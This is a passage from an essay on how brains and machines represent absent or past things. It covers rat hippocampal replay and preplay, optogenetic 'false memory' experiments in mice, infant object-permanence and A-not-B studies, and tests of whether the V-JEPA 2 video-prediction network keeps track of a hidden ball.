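The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If cells fire in the order ABCDE on the track and ABCED at rest, the result is 0.9. Matches can happen by chance, since four cells firing in random order match the track order perfectly, forwards or backwards, one time in twelve. Researchers therefore shuffle the cells many times and count only matches that are closer than nearly all the shuffled ones.

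In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats paused after running between two food sites, their place cells often fired in reverse order. According to *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, this was easiest to observe on a new track, where it occurred even after the first lap. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* lists several later studies that found the same thing.

A reversed sequence is more than a repetition, but it need not represent the run. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* describes a mechanism that had led György Buzsáki to predict such sequences. Place cells receive some input even when the animal is far from where they normally fire, but too little to excite them. If they become easier to excite when the rat stops, the cells for the nearest places will fire first, followed by those for more distant places. The order would then depend on the rat's current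 location rather than on a record of that run.

### Sequences before the run

The firing order may even exist before the animal has run anywhere. In *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010) recorded from three mice resting on a familiar track, then removed a barrier and let them explore a new arm. Enough of the relevant cells fired in roughly 530 of the resting bursts, and 75 of these (14.2%) matched the order in which the cells later fired on the new arm. Chance would have produced about 17 matches. Four other mice that had never been on a track rested in a high-walled box before their first run, and 16.1% of their bursts matched the order in which their cells fired on that run.

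If preplay is real, a burst that matches an earlier run is weak evidence that the run left a trace, because the cells might have fired in that order anyway. Preplay also shows that resemblance proves little about what a burst represents, since a burst in the high-walled box may closely resemble the coming run but can't carry information about the layout of a track the mouse has never encountered.

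Silva, Feng and Foster (2015), in *Trajectory events across hippocampal place-cells require previous experience*, rejected preplay. Part of the dispute is about statistics. Dragoi and Tonegawa's test treated each burst as independent, and gave a probability of less than one in 10³² that so many would match the later run by chance. But if a mouse's hippocampus tends to repeat a few firing orders, and one of them happens to resemble the order in the later run, many bursts will match. With three mice, each running in two directions, there were only six orders to match. The extreme probability is therefore hard to accept as stated, though this doesn't show that the effect is absent. Defenders of preplay reply that poor statistical choices can also hide it, and they report finding it in two other sets of recordings.

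Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, suggest a compromise in which a replayed sequence partly predates the run and partly results from it. They found that some fast-firing cells, which are not very selective about place, change little from sleep to exploration to sleep. Slow-firing cells become much more selective during exploration and then take a larger part in ripples. Only what the run changed can provide information about the run, so researchers need to compare the rest after it with the rest before.

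### Paths the rat never took

Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal Replay is Not a Simple Function of Experience*, let rats learn both sides of a maze. In later sessions, the rats ran only on the left, only on the right, or on each side in turn. While eating on one side, they sometimes replayed the other, even when they had not run there that day. Some replayed sequences followed shortcuts that no rat had taken. According to a summary by IGERT, an American research training programme, each shortcut joined a forward piece of one path to a backward piece of another.

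These shortcuts are false as records of a run but may be correct as parts of a map, since a rat might be able to go that way. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* describes sequences for places the rats had never been. The rats saw food in an arm of a maze that they could not enter, and their place cells then fired in sequences that matched their later runs through it. An equally visible arm without food had no such effect. The paper's reviewers pointed out that this conflicts with Dragoi and Tonegawa, whose mice had no view of the track and no food to attract them.

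In Pfeiffer and Foster's (2013) *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, four rats foraged in a two-metre by two-metre arena with 36 wells. They alternated between searching for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning for more to a "home" well, which changed only from one day to the next. They reached the home well much faster than the other wells, so they were remembering it rather than detecting the chocolate from a distance.

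Pfeiffer and Foster recorded 2,028 sequences, each covering between 40 centimetres and two metres. When a rat was away from home, its sequences tended to end at the home well. They also matched the path it was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This held even in the first 19 trials of each day, when the rat had not yet made that journey. The direction the rat was facing did not fully explain the match.

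The home well still exists while the rat is away from it, so it is an absent object rather than a past one. The sequences depend on what the rat learned earlier in the day, but their accuracy depends on where the well is now, not on how the rat's first visit went. They are good evidence that rats can represent a place they are not in, but much weaker evidence that rats represent an earlier visit.

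### Does the rat use replay?

A correlation between replay and behaviour doesn't show that the rat uses the replay. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, tested whether it does by interrupting replay. Rats ran on a W-shaped track and received food for visiting the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. A rat in an outer arm only had to return to the centre, but from there it had to choose the outer arm it had not just visited.

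Whenever the equipment detected a ripple in one of six rats, it delivered an electrical pulse that stopped the ripple within 25 milliseconds. Four control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, too late to interfere, and four more received none. Over eight days, all six rats with interrupted ripples learned the choice between outer arms more slowly than any of the other eight, but they learned normally when the task was to return to the centre. Their place cells remained as stable as those of the control rats, so the pulses had not simply damaged their sense of location.

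On the outward choice, a rat that has just visited the left arm must go right. If replay helps it choose, the rat must respond to the left arm as the one it has visited, not the one to visit. But the pulse removes everything in a ripple, so the experiment doesn't show which sequences mattered. It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* reports no impairment in tasks where rats repeatedly had to learn new locations. By contrast, *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that an efficient route appeared in replay before rats began to use it, and that they needed replay to settle into it.

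Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, compared replay with individual choices in four rats. On each trial, a rat had to pause and then choose one of eight maze arms. Only one arm contained food, and after 4 to 15 rewards the food moved to another arm without warning. While a rat was searching for the new food arm, about 20% of its replays of the arms showed the previous one, against 12.5% expected by chance. The arm it had just visited appeared less often than chance. The arm it was about to choose appeared only slightly more often than chance, and not in every rat.

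The replays also did not explain the rats' mistakes. A statistical model given the number of replays of each relevant arm could hardly distinguish correct choices from errors. The rats stopped favouring an old food arm within a few trials, but kept replaying it while the food moved at least twice more. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps preserve memories of places that were rewarding or that the rat has not visited lately.

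They also suggest that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed the home well because they had repeatedly found reward there, not because they were about to go there. This cannot be the whole explanation. When the rats were about to go somewhere else, their sequences matched that path too, and showed the home well less. The tasks may have made different demands, since Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to find new routes across an open floor, while Gillespie's chose between arms they knew well.

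Whether a replay can be wrong depends on which of these accounts is correct. As a plan, a replay of an arm that used to hold food is bad, because the arm is now empty, but as a memory of where the food was, it is accurate. A replay of a shortcut that no rat has taken is false as a record but may be a good plan. So neuroscientists who disagree about what replay is for also disagree, in effect, about what it represents.

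### Separating replay from the present

When a rat pauses and its cells for the left arm of a maze fire, it doesn't behave as though it were in that arm. Something must keep the replay separate from the rat's sense of where it is, and the brain's rhythms may help. While a rat explores, its hippocampus shows a rhythm called theta, which is slower than ripples. Pfeiffer and Foster found that theta was weak just before and after their sequences. Other parts of the brain could in principle treat firing during theta as information about the present and firing during ripples as something else.

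The separation is not complete. According to *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*, sensory signals and internal activity drive the hippocampus at the same time while the animal is awake, and many replays start from where the rat is standing. More importantly, ripples accompany sequences for old food arms, upcoming paths and shortcuts, so a ripple could at most mark a sequence as not current, but couldn't mark it as past.

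A brain could also keep a memory apart from a perception by storing the two in different patterns across the same cells. Libby and Buschman (2021), in *Rotational dynamics reduce interference between sensory and memory representations*, found such an arrangement in the auditory cortex of mice that heard sequences of sounds. Some cells kept their preference for one sound over another once the sound was over, while others reversed it. Suppose there is one cell of each type. Relative to their average firing, both go up by 1 when the mouse hears sound A, and both go down by 1 when it hears B. When A is over, the first cell stays at +1 and the second changes to −1. Adding the two values then shows which sound is playing, and subtracting the second from the first shows which one came before:

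hearing A: (1, 1)  remembering A: (1, −1)
hearing B: (−1, −1)  remembering B: (−1, 1)

If the mouse hears B while it still remembers A, the values add up to (0, −2). The sum of these two numbers is −2, which indicates that B is playing, and their difference is 2, which indicates that A came before. This comes closer than a ripple does to marking a sound as past, because the remembered sound has its own format. But the mice only had to listen, so the experiment doesn't show that they used the difference.

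In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that sleeping mice also keep recent and older memories apart. Replay of recent experience was more common when the pupils were small, and replay of older experience when they were large. Interrupting ripples impaired recall of recent memories only if the pupils were small at the time. This separation may stop new memories from interfering with old ones, but it doesn't show that a mouse treats either as a memory of something earlier.

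James held that the setting that returns with an event marks it as past. Takahashi (2015), in *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences*, found that replay includes at least some of the setting. His rats performed three tasks in one maze, and their replays differed with the task as well as with the path. Takahashi regards this as a simple form of remembering events. But replays at the decision point also predicted which combination of path and task would be rewarded, so they may have been about the current trial.

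A recent computer model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* gives the setting a larger role. It stores each experience with a slowly changing context, and reactivating either one helps bring back the other. The model reproduces Gupta's finding that rats replayed the side of the maze they were not on. It therefore explains how a setting could return, but not what would mark it as earlier.

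### Switching memory cells on with light

Replay happens spontaneously, so researchers can't easily tell what a given sequence does. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, controlled the excitation. They altered mice so that active cells in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, produced a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food prevented this, so the researchers could choose when to label cells. They withdrew the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in one box, and put the drug back. Later they placed the mice in a different box, where nothing bad had happened, and shone light on the labelled cells through a thin fibre. The mice froze when the light was on, as frightened mice do.

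Control mice ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had received no shocks did not freeze, although a similar proportion of their cells was light-sensitive, so exciting these cells is not frightening in itself. Shocked mice whose cells carried only a fluorescent protein did not freeze either, so the light alone was not the cause. Other mice had cells labelled in a harmless box before receiving shocks in another, and exciting those cells did not make them freeze, even though they had learned to fear the box with the shocks.

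In these experiments, the light excited a particular group of cells together, so it reproduced their activity but not its original timing. This was enough to make a mouse freeze, but only if the mouse had been shocked while those cells were active. The result fits James's scheme of worn paths better than it might seem to, except that here the path leads to fear.

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a false memory in the hippocampus*, used the same technique to form a new path. They labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, A. The next day they shocked the mice in box B while using light to excite the cells labelled in A. When the mice returned to A, they froze, though they had never been shocked there. They did not freeze in an unfamiliar third box. In another version, mice avoided the part of an apparatus where the researchers had labelled their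 cells.

The mice therefore feared a particular place, which general alarm would not explain. Their fear was also mistaken, because box A had always been safe. There is a good case that the labelled cells represent box A, because they carried information about it, and the mice used that information and made an error as a result. The title's claim of a false *memory* is harder to establish. The mice may represent A as a place where they were shocked, or merely as dangerous. In a case from 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with amnesia as they shook hands. She later refused to shake his hand but could not remember why. A mouse that freezes in box A may likewise fear the box without seeming to remember a shock there.

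### What behaviour would show a memory of the past?

A mouse may freeze because it remembers a shock, expects one or is simply afraid again, and freezing can't show which. A better test needs a task in which a past event calls for a different response than the same event happening now. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found such a task for scrub jays in 1998. The birds preferred worms to peanuts, but worms go bad. Birds that had learned this searched for worms they had hidden four hours earlier, but after 124 hours they went to the peanuts instead. They responded to how long ago they had hidden the food as well as where.

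The W-shaped track would allow a similar test in rats, if researchers could excite the cells for one arm alone. Suppose a rat has just come from the right arm, pauses in the centre, and should now go left. The researchers excite its cells for the left arm. If the rat takes this activity as a plan, it will correctly go left. If it takes the activity as a trace of where it has just been, it will go right because it is mistaken about which arm it came from.

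Such a rat may have learned only to turn away from whichever arm its re-excited cells correspond to. But this habit gets it food only because the re-excited cells are normally the ones for the arm it visited last. On a view like Dretske's, that would be a reason to say that the cells' activity stands for the last visit, whether or not the rat has any feeling of having been there before.

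## Infants and the hidden toy

Babies, like rats, cannot tell researchers what they remember. Psychologists have to infer whether a baby represents a hidden toy from where the baby reaches, what it copies and how long it looks. These measures often give conflicting results. For example, looking times suggest that infants react to hidden objects several months before they will search for them.

### Piaget on absent objects

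The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used "representation" in a broad sense for all thought and in a narrow sense for evoking something absent, for example through a mental image or a word. He regarded the narrow sense as representation proper and explained it in *Play, Dreams and Imitation in Childhood* (1945). A baby who sees a rattle and grasps it is not representing it in the narrow sense.

Piaget thought that children cannot call absent things to mind until the middle of their second year. Before that, they gradually acquire object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody perceives them. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) quotes his view that an object is at first "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes".

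His main evidence was that babies younger than about nine months don't lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen someone cover, though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He knew that younger babies look further along the path of a moving object when they lose sight of it, but he thought they were only continuing what they were already doing. He was more impressed when a baby who couldn't reach a ball behind a cushion tried something different, such as pulling the cushion aside.

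Even babies who search for a hidden toy make a mistake called the "A-not-B error." *Connecting the Dots* describes the usual procedure. An experimenter hides a toy several times in one well, A, and the baby retrieves it each time. The experimenter then hides it in a second well, B, while the baby watches. Babies of eight to ten months typically reach to A again, but by about 12 months they usually reach to B. Piaget took the error as a sign that the younger babies still thought of the toy as something that reaching to A would produce.

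Piaget also relied on delayed imitation. When his daughter Jacqueline was 16 months old, she watched a visiting boy scream and stamp in his playpen. The next day she did the same in hers, with nobody there to copy. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1988 that even nine-month-olds who had seen simple actions performed them a day later more often than babies who had not seen them.

The babies copy a past action, whereas a toy under a cloth is only absent. But someone can copy an action without thinking of the earlier occasion, just as H.M. improved at mirror drawing without remembering that he had practised. Some evidence suggests that delayed imitation differs from such skills. McDonough and colleagues found in 1995 that adults with amnesia, unlike healthy adults, did not benefit from having watched the actions earlier. So delayed imitation probably depends on the kind of memory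 that amnesia damages, though this doesn't show that a baby regards the action as something it saw before.

### The rotating screen

To get a toy hidden under a cloth, a baby has to move the cloth and then grasp the toy, and Piaget himself had found that babies begin to combine actions in this way only at about nine months. A younger baby might therefore know that the toy is there but be unable to get it. Baillargeon and colleagues needed a test that required only looking, so they used the violation-of-expectation method, which assumes that infants look longer at an event that goes against what they expect.

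They showed 21 infants, about five and a half months old, a screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. It rose from lying flat towards the infant, turned through 180° until it lay flat on the far side, and came back. Each infant watched this until its looking time had fallen by about half, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen, in its path, and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen hid the box, stopped against it after 120° and returned. In the impossible event, the screen made the full turn, as though nothing were behind it, and then returned to reveal the box. (The experimenters did this by switching the lights, unnoticed, between two matching displays, one of which had no box.)

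The infants looked longer at the full turn than at the 120° turn, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. If they had been attending only to the screen, they should have looked longer at the 120° turn, because they had already seen the full turn many times. Baillargeon and colleagues gave the average looking times only as a graph. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the test with infants of four and a half months, who looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7.

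To check whether infants simply found the full turn more interesting, the 1985 experimenters placed the box beside the screen's path for another 22 infants, so that both turns were possible. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full turn first initially looked longer at it. In the 1987 experiment, control infants who saw no box looked at the full turn for 15.1 seconds and at the shorter one for 16.2.

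If infants represent the box behind the screen, the method works by making them misrepresent it. During the impossible event, the box is not where they take it to be, and their surprise, if it is surprise, depends on this error.

### Novelty and familiarity

Infants tend to prefer new sights once they have fully taken in the old ones, but often prefer a familiar sight while they are still taking it in. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that a preference for the familiar full turn could explain the 1985 result. They used a simple model of looking time. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, C the effect of a change in the screen's turn since habituation, B the effect of a change in whether there is a box, and P the effect of impossibility. After habituation to the full turn without a box, the model gives

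impossible event: L − C + B + P
possible event: L + C + B − P

The difference between them is 2P − 2C, so infants will look longer at the impossible event if impossibility surprises them (P is positive) or if they prefer the familiar turn (C is negative). Without the box, the same two turns differ by only −2C, so testing infants with and without the box separates the two explanations.

Bogartz and colleagues did this with infants of five and a half months. The 12 who had habituated to the full turn without a box looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and at the possible one for 18.7. This was the opposite of the 1985 result, though the difference could have been due to chance. Without the box, they again looked less at the full turn, by about three seconds, so the event's impossibility did not seem to increase their looking time. Other infants, who had habituated to the impossible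 event itself, lost interest in it at least as quickly as others did in the possible one, which is hard to explain if the impossible event surprised them.

In a second experiment, Bogartz and colleagues varied how familiar the full turn was. Infants who had seen it on three trials looked longer at the impossible event, while those who had seen it on seven looked longer at the possible one. This is better evidence than their first experiment, in which they used the looking times they wanted to explain to sort infants into those who preferred novelty and those who preferred familiarity. They also cite a study by Schilling, who obtained the original result but reversed it by first familiarising infants with the shorter turn.

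These experiments show that a preference for the familiar can produce the 1985 result, but they don't show that it did. The control infants in 1985 and 1987 had also habituated to the full turn. If infants in those laboratories preferred a familiar turn, the control infants should have looked longer at it too, but overall they did not. The youngest infants in Baillargeon's study, at three and a half months, also fit the familiarity explanation badly. Only those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, whereas one would expect slow habituators to prefer the familiar turn, because they would still be taking it in. But the slow habituators had also spent more time watching the full turn, so it isn't certain which group knew it better.

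Meltzoff and Moore (1998) proposed another explanation. Infants remember a box standing in a certain place, and when the screen lies flat on the far side, they can see that place again and the box isn't there. To notice the mismatch, they need only a representation of what they saw earlier, not the belief that the box still exists while hidden. This fits the controls, where there is no mismatch because there is no box or the box is beside the screen. Bogartz and colleagues reply that the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why the number of earlier trials matters so much.

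The timing of the infants' reaction could help show whether they represent the hidden box. An infant who does should react as soon as the screen passes the point where the box ought to stop it, while one who only compares what it sees with what it saw should react a little later, when the empty place comes into view. Total looking time per trial can't distinguish between the two.

### Later tests of looking

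Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found another problem with looking time. Six-month-olds looked longer both when someone had secretly switched one object for another and when they were shown a new object, but only the secret switch made them look more at other people. This suggests that infants distinguish a violation from mere novelty, even when looking time does not show it.

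Researchers have also measured infants' pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. According to *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, published in 2020, 18-month-olds spontaneously represent hidden objects but ten-month-olds do not. Since most ten-month-olds will search under a cloth for a toy, their failure may be due more to the test than to their abilities.

Because individual experiments like these are usually small, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They concluded that infants look longer at what is visually new and, independently, at what is unexpected. Visual novelty is therefore unlikely to explain all the findings, though it could still explain some, such as the rotating-screen result. An average across many kinds of event also doesn't show that infants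 represent a hidden object, because some events are unexpected even when everything is in view.

### A memory too weak for reaching

If five-month-olds do represent the box, it is puzzling that they don't search for hidden toys. Baillargeon proposed that they can't yet combine the necessary actions. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested this by teaching seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. Once 12 infants had learned to do this, the experimenters put a screen in front of the toy, transparent on some trials and opaque on others. The infants had to pull the towel in the same way with either screen. Half the trials had no toy, to measure how often infants pulled the towel for its own sake.

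With the transparent screen, infants pulled the towel on an average of 5.1 of seven trials with a toy and 2.3 of seven without one. With the opaque screen, the averages were 3.2 and 2.5. So the infants could perform the action, but the toy influenced them much less when they couldn't see it. The sample was small, and ten other infants never learned to pull the towel reliably. Shinskey and Munakata (2001) acknowledged a limitation in the earlier evidence and reported a further study that they considered decisive against Baillargeon's explanation. Infants might still have remembered the hidden toy but lost interest in it.

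Munakata and colleagues proposed instead that a memory can be strong enough for one purpose and too weak for another. In their computer model, some units respond only to what is visible, while others also receive their own previous activity, so they can stay active after an object disappears. The model uses this second group to predict what will come into view, and a failed prediction leads to longer looking. With experience, the connections strengthen and the activity lasts longer. Munakata and colleagues suggest that weak activity is enough to produce a prediction, but reaching takes more effort and needs a stronger signal.

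This could also explain why five-month-olds reach for objects in the dark. A visible cloth gives the infant evidence that nothing is there, which a weak memory can't overcome, and darkness doesn't. But five-month-olds have reacted to an impossible event involving a hidden object after a delay of three or four minutes. A weak trace that depends on continuing activity should not last that long, so the infants may also have relied on lasting changes in their neural connections.

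### Two mechanisms for the A-not-B error

Munakata's *Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (1998) extends this approach to the A-not-B error and distinguishes active from latent memory. When a baby sees the toy go into B, some units become active and partly sustain their own activity. But the earlier trials have changed the connections so that A is easier to activate. The baby reaches to A if the active memory of B becomes too weak to overcome this bias. According to LibreTexts' *Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A not B Task*, younger and older babies in the model differ only in how strongly the active-memory units excite one another.

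In *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner and colleagues explained the error without giving babies any concept of an object. Their model is a field of activation spread over the directions in which a baby can reach. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, gives the equation:

τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

Here u is the activation for reaching in direction x at time t, and τ sets how quickly it changes. The term −u makes activation decay towards a resting level h, which is below zero. S is the input, such as the sight of someone hiding a toy. In the last term, σ picks out the directions that are already active, and w makes them strengthen their neighbours and suppress directions further away. When activation for a direction passes a threshold, the baby reaches that way.

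Each reach also leaves a trace that makes the same reach easier next time. According to *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior*, seeing the toy go into B on a B trial raises activation for B, but that activation fades during the delay while the trace of reaching to A persists. So the longer the baby waits, the more likely it is to reach to A. Thelen and her colleagues modelled older babies by raising h, which lets the activation for B sustain itself.

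The two models therefore explain the effect of delay in nearly the same way. Suppose support for B starts at 1 and keeps 80% of its strength each second, while earlier trials have left a steady 0.4 in favour of A. After three seconds, support for B is 0.51 and the baby reaches correctly, but after five it is 0.33 and the baby reaches to A. A baby whose support for B kept 90% of its strength each second would still have 0.59 after five seconds and would reach to B. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* reports that ten-month-olds make more errors after five seconds than after none, but this supports both models equally.

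Munakata's approach and Thelen's model differ in what the activity for B is about. In Munakata's approach, the same activity can lead an infant to expect a toy and, if it is strong enough, to reach for one. In Thelen's model, the activity is a plan to reach in a certain direction. The trace of earlier reaches resembles James's worn gutter, since it makes the same reach more likely to happen again. It doesn't stand for the toy or for the earlier occasions, so when a reach to A fails, the trace isn't wrong about where the toy is.

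### Predictions that separate them

If the error comes from planning reaches, babies should make it even when nothing is hidden. Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues reported in 1999 that they do. An experimenter repeatedly drew babies' attention to one of two visible objects and let them reach for it, then drew their attention to the other. Babies of eight to ten months looked at the second object but often reached for the first. This counts against Piaget's explanation, but less clearly against Munakata's, because a baby might still need an active memory of which object the experimenter had just pointed out. The result also has to be reconciled with a 1985 experiment by Sophian and Yengo, cited by Munakata and colleagues. When babies could see the toy at B but reached elsewhere, they chose a third place as often as A, so their errors seemed random.

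If the trace belongs to a particular movement, a change in the baby's body between the A and B trials should also matter. Smith and her colleagues found that babies made fewer errors if they sat for the A trials and stood for the B trials. Munakata's model does not obviously explain this. Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017), in *Integration of Thought and Action*, found that weights on the arms helped 24-month-olds search more accurately, extending an earlier finding with 29-month-olds. But the children were following a hidden object's movements, not switching from A to B, and they wore the weights throughout. The weights may have helped by slowing their reaching and giving them time to think.

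Thelen's model has more trouble explaining why babies also make the error after only watching someone hide and reveal the toy at A, without ever reaching there. Thelen's supporters could say that watching makes a baby start to plan a reach, and that this planning leaves its own trace, but then the explanation relies less on what the baby has done. Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, questioned how much the model depends on the body and how closely children's behaviour is tied to particular kinds of response.

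Many researchers no longer use the task mainly to study object permanence. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, a 2026 review, describes it as one of the most widely used tests of infants' ability to keep information in mind and hold back a practised response. Testing what babies expect to find would tell us more about representation. In 1972 LeCompte and Gratch hid one toy and secretly replaced it with another. Nine-month-olds who uncovered the wrong toy were mildly puzzled and turned their attention to it, while 18-month-olds searched for the missing one. A plan to reach in a certain direction does not easily explain the older children's search, because they had already reached the right place and found a toy there.

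## Video-prediction networks and the hidden ball

Researchers can hide part of an artificial network's input and read off what the network predicts for the hidden part, which they can't do with an infant. Several laboratories now train networks on large amounts of video, hoping to use them as "world models" that predict what will happen so that a robot can plan. If a robot puts a cup in a cupboard and shuts the door, its model should still predict that the cup will be there when the door opens.

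### How V-JEPA 2 works

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a network that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The software divides each video into small blocks, two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides many of them. An encoder turns the visible blocks into activations. A predictor then receives these activations, together with markers that show where the hidden blocks are, and infers the activations that belong there. A second encoder, which receives the whole video, supplies the correct answers. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error

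‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the video, y is the whole video, E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor and Δ stands for the markers. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The second encoder's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's. Without this arrangement, the network could eliminate the error by producing the same activations for every video.

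V-JEPA 2 predicts activations instead of pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. But its prediction is therefore a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell just by looking at it whether it includes a ball.

The network also takes in a whole clip at once. If its prediction loses a ball after 0.3 seconds of video, the frames that show the ball are still part of the input. The predictor can therefore use the earlier frames to fill in the later ones without storing anything from one moment to the next.

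### Two versions of the same scene

Xie and Alanwar rendered simple scenes in which a ball moves along a row and, at a certain frame, either carries on or vanishes. The two versions are identical before that frame and afterwards differ only in the strip along which the ball was moving. Xie and Alanwar removed this strip from the encoder's input from that frame onwards, so the remaining input was the same for both versions, and had the predictor fill in the missing strip. They also ran the encoder on each complete version to get the strip's activations with and without the ball. They then checked whether the prediction, at the place where the ball should be, was closer to the activations with the ball or to those without it.

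They call this a belief probe, though it needs no training, unlike the probes described earlier. For each moment, it gives the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. The scenes vary in the size of the ball and the number of other moving objects. Because the share is calculated by counting scenes, it does not measure a degree of confidence inside the network.

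To measure how close each decision is, they calculate a signed distance:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

The prediction is ẑ, and the other two terms are the encoder's activations for the strip without the ball and with it. Suppose there were only two activations, (10, 0) when the ball is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, and the prediction is (4, 3). Its distance from "absent" is 4 + 3 = 7 and its distance from "present" is 6 + 3 = 9, so e = (7 − 9)/10 = −0.2 and the scene counts as "absent". A prediction of (6, 3) would give +0.2 and count as "present". The first prediction still lies 40% of the way from "absent" to "present", so a scene can count as "absent" even when the prediction retains some trace of the ball.

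A vague prediction could also be closer to one version than the other by chance. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a control in which they never drew a ball, so every "present" was a false alarm. At the first hidden step, the ViT-H model of V-JEPA 2 gave "present" in 30% of these scenes.

### What happens to the ball

Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 in three sizes, ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, in increasing order. The largest has an encoder with about a billion weights. At the first hidden step, the prediction matched the version with a moving ball in 58% of scenes with ViT-L, 92% with ViT-H and 98% with ViT-g. After another 0.27 seconds, the match rate had fallen to zero for ViT-L and ViT-H and to 17% for ViT-g.

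The "present" result lasted longer when the ball was stationary. From about half a second onwards, the result was "present" in 41% of scenes on average for ViT-H, 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. In the controls without a ball, it was at most 7%.

The predictor didn't fill the gap even when the ball was visible before and after it. When Xie and Alanwar uncovered the strip for the last four frames, with the ball in view, the prediction changed only in the step next to those frames, where "present" rose from 0% to 15%. The predictor seems to base its prediction on whatever surrounds the hidden region at the same instant, which in these scenes is mostly background.

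V-JEPA 2's training may have encouraged this, since it hides the same regions in every frame. But training also hides about 90% of the picture, whereas the test left most of it visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the surroundings as well, and showed the ball for longer beforehand, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. So ViT-H can use the ball's past when little else is visible.

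### Information that the predictor barely uses

Xie and Alanwar could read the contents of a closed box from the network's encoder. A probe trained on the encoder's activations can also tell whether a visible ball is present, even one only eight pixels wide. The predictor makes little use of this information. When the box opened after about half a second and the predictor had to predict what was inside, its prediction matched the version with the ball in 5% of scenes. When the box opened after two seconds, the prediction matched that version in none.

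This comparison uses a trained probe for the encoder and a simple measure of distance for the predictor, so the difference in results might come from the methods. Xie and Alanwar therefore applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

They then trained a new probe on the predictor's output, and this one could distinguish scenes in which a ball had gone into the box from scenes without one at least 99% of the time. So the output carries information about the ball, but it lacks the pattern that the encoder produces when a ball is there. In Harding's terms, the output meets the information condition, but the network hardly uses the information in its task of predicting the encoder's activations.

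The signed distance also shows that some trace of the hidden ball survives in the prediction. In ViT-H it went from +0.014 to −0.030 as the share of "present" decisions fell from 92% to zero, so a small change reversed nearly every decision. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from "absent" to "present", which was 40% in the example above. For a moving ball hidden for half a second, the figure was 43%, compared with 14% when there had never been a ball. After nearly three seconds it was still 33%, compared with 13%.

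It is hard to say whether this weak trace represents the ball. Munakata and her colleagues thought an infant's memory could be too weak to guide reaching but strong enough to affect looking. Nobody has shown that the trace in V-JEPA 2 has a lesser effect of this kind. A sudden change of answer may also make the network seem to have lost more than it has. When training penalises absolute differences, the best guess between two possible values is the more likely one, so an ideal predictor would switch completely as the probability of a ball fell from just above one half to just below it.

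*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) suggests that the problem may begin in the encoder's last layers. It reports that V-JEPA 2 does better on a test with possible and impossible videos when its predictor uses the encoder's middle layers. The paper's tentative explanation is that information about speed is most closely tied to the right object in the middle layers, while the last layers serve the training task and needn't preserve information about objects.

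The predictor can be wrong about the ball. It is trained to match what the encoder would produce for the hidden region, so by that standard a prediction that matches an empty strip is wrong if the ball is there. The network also receives markers for missing blocks and a code for each block's position in the clip, which give it a way to mark absence and time. But these apply to blocks of video, and nothing similar marks a ball as hidden or as something that appeared before.

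### Copying the last view

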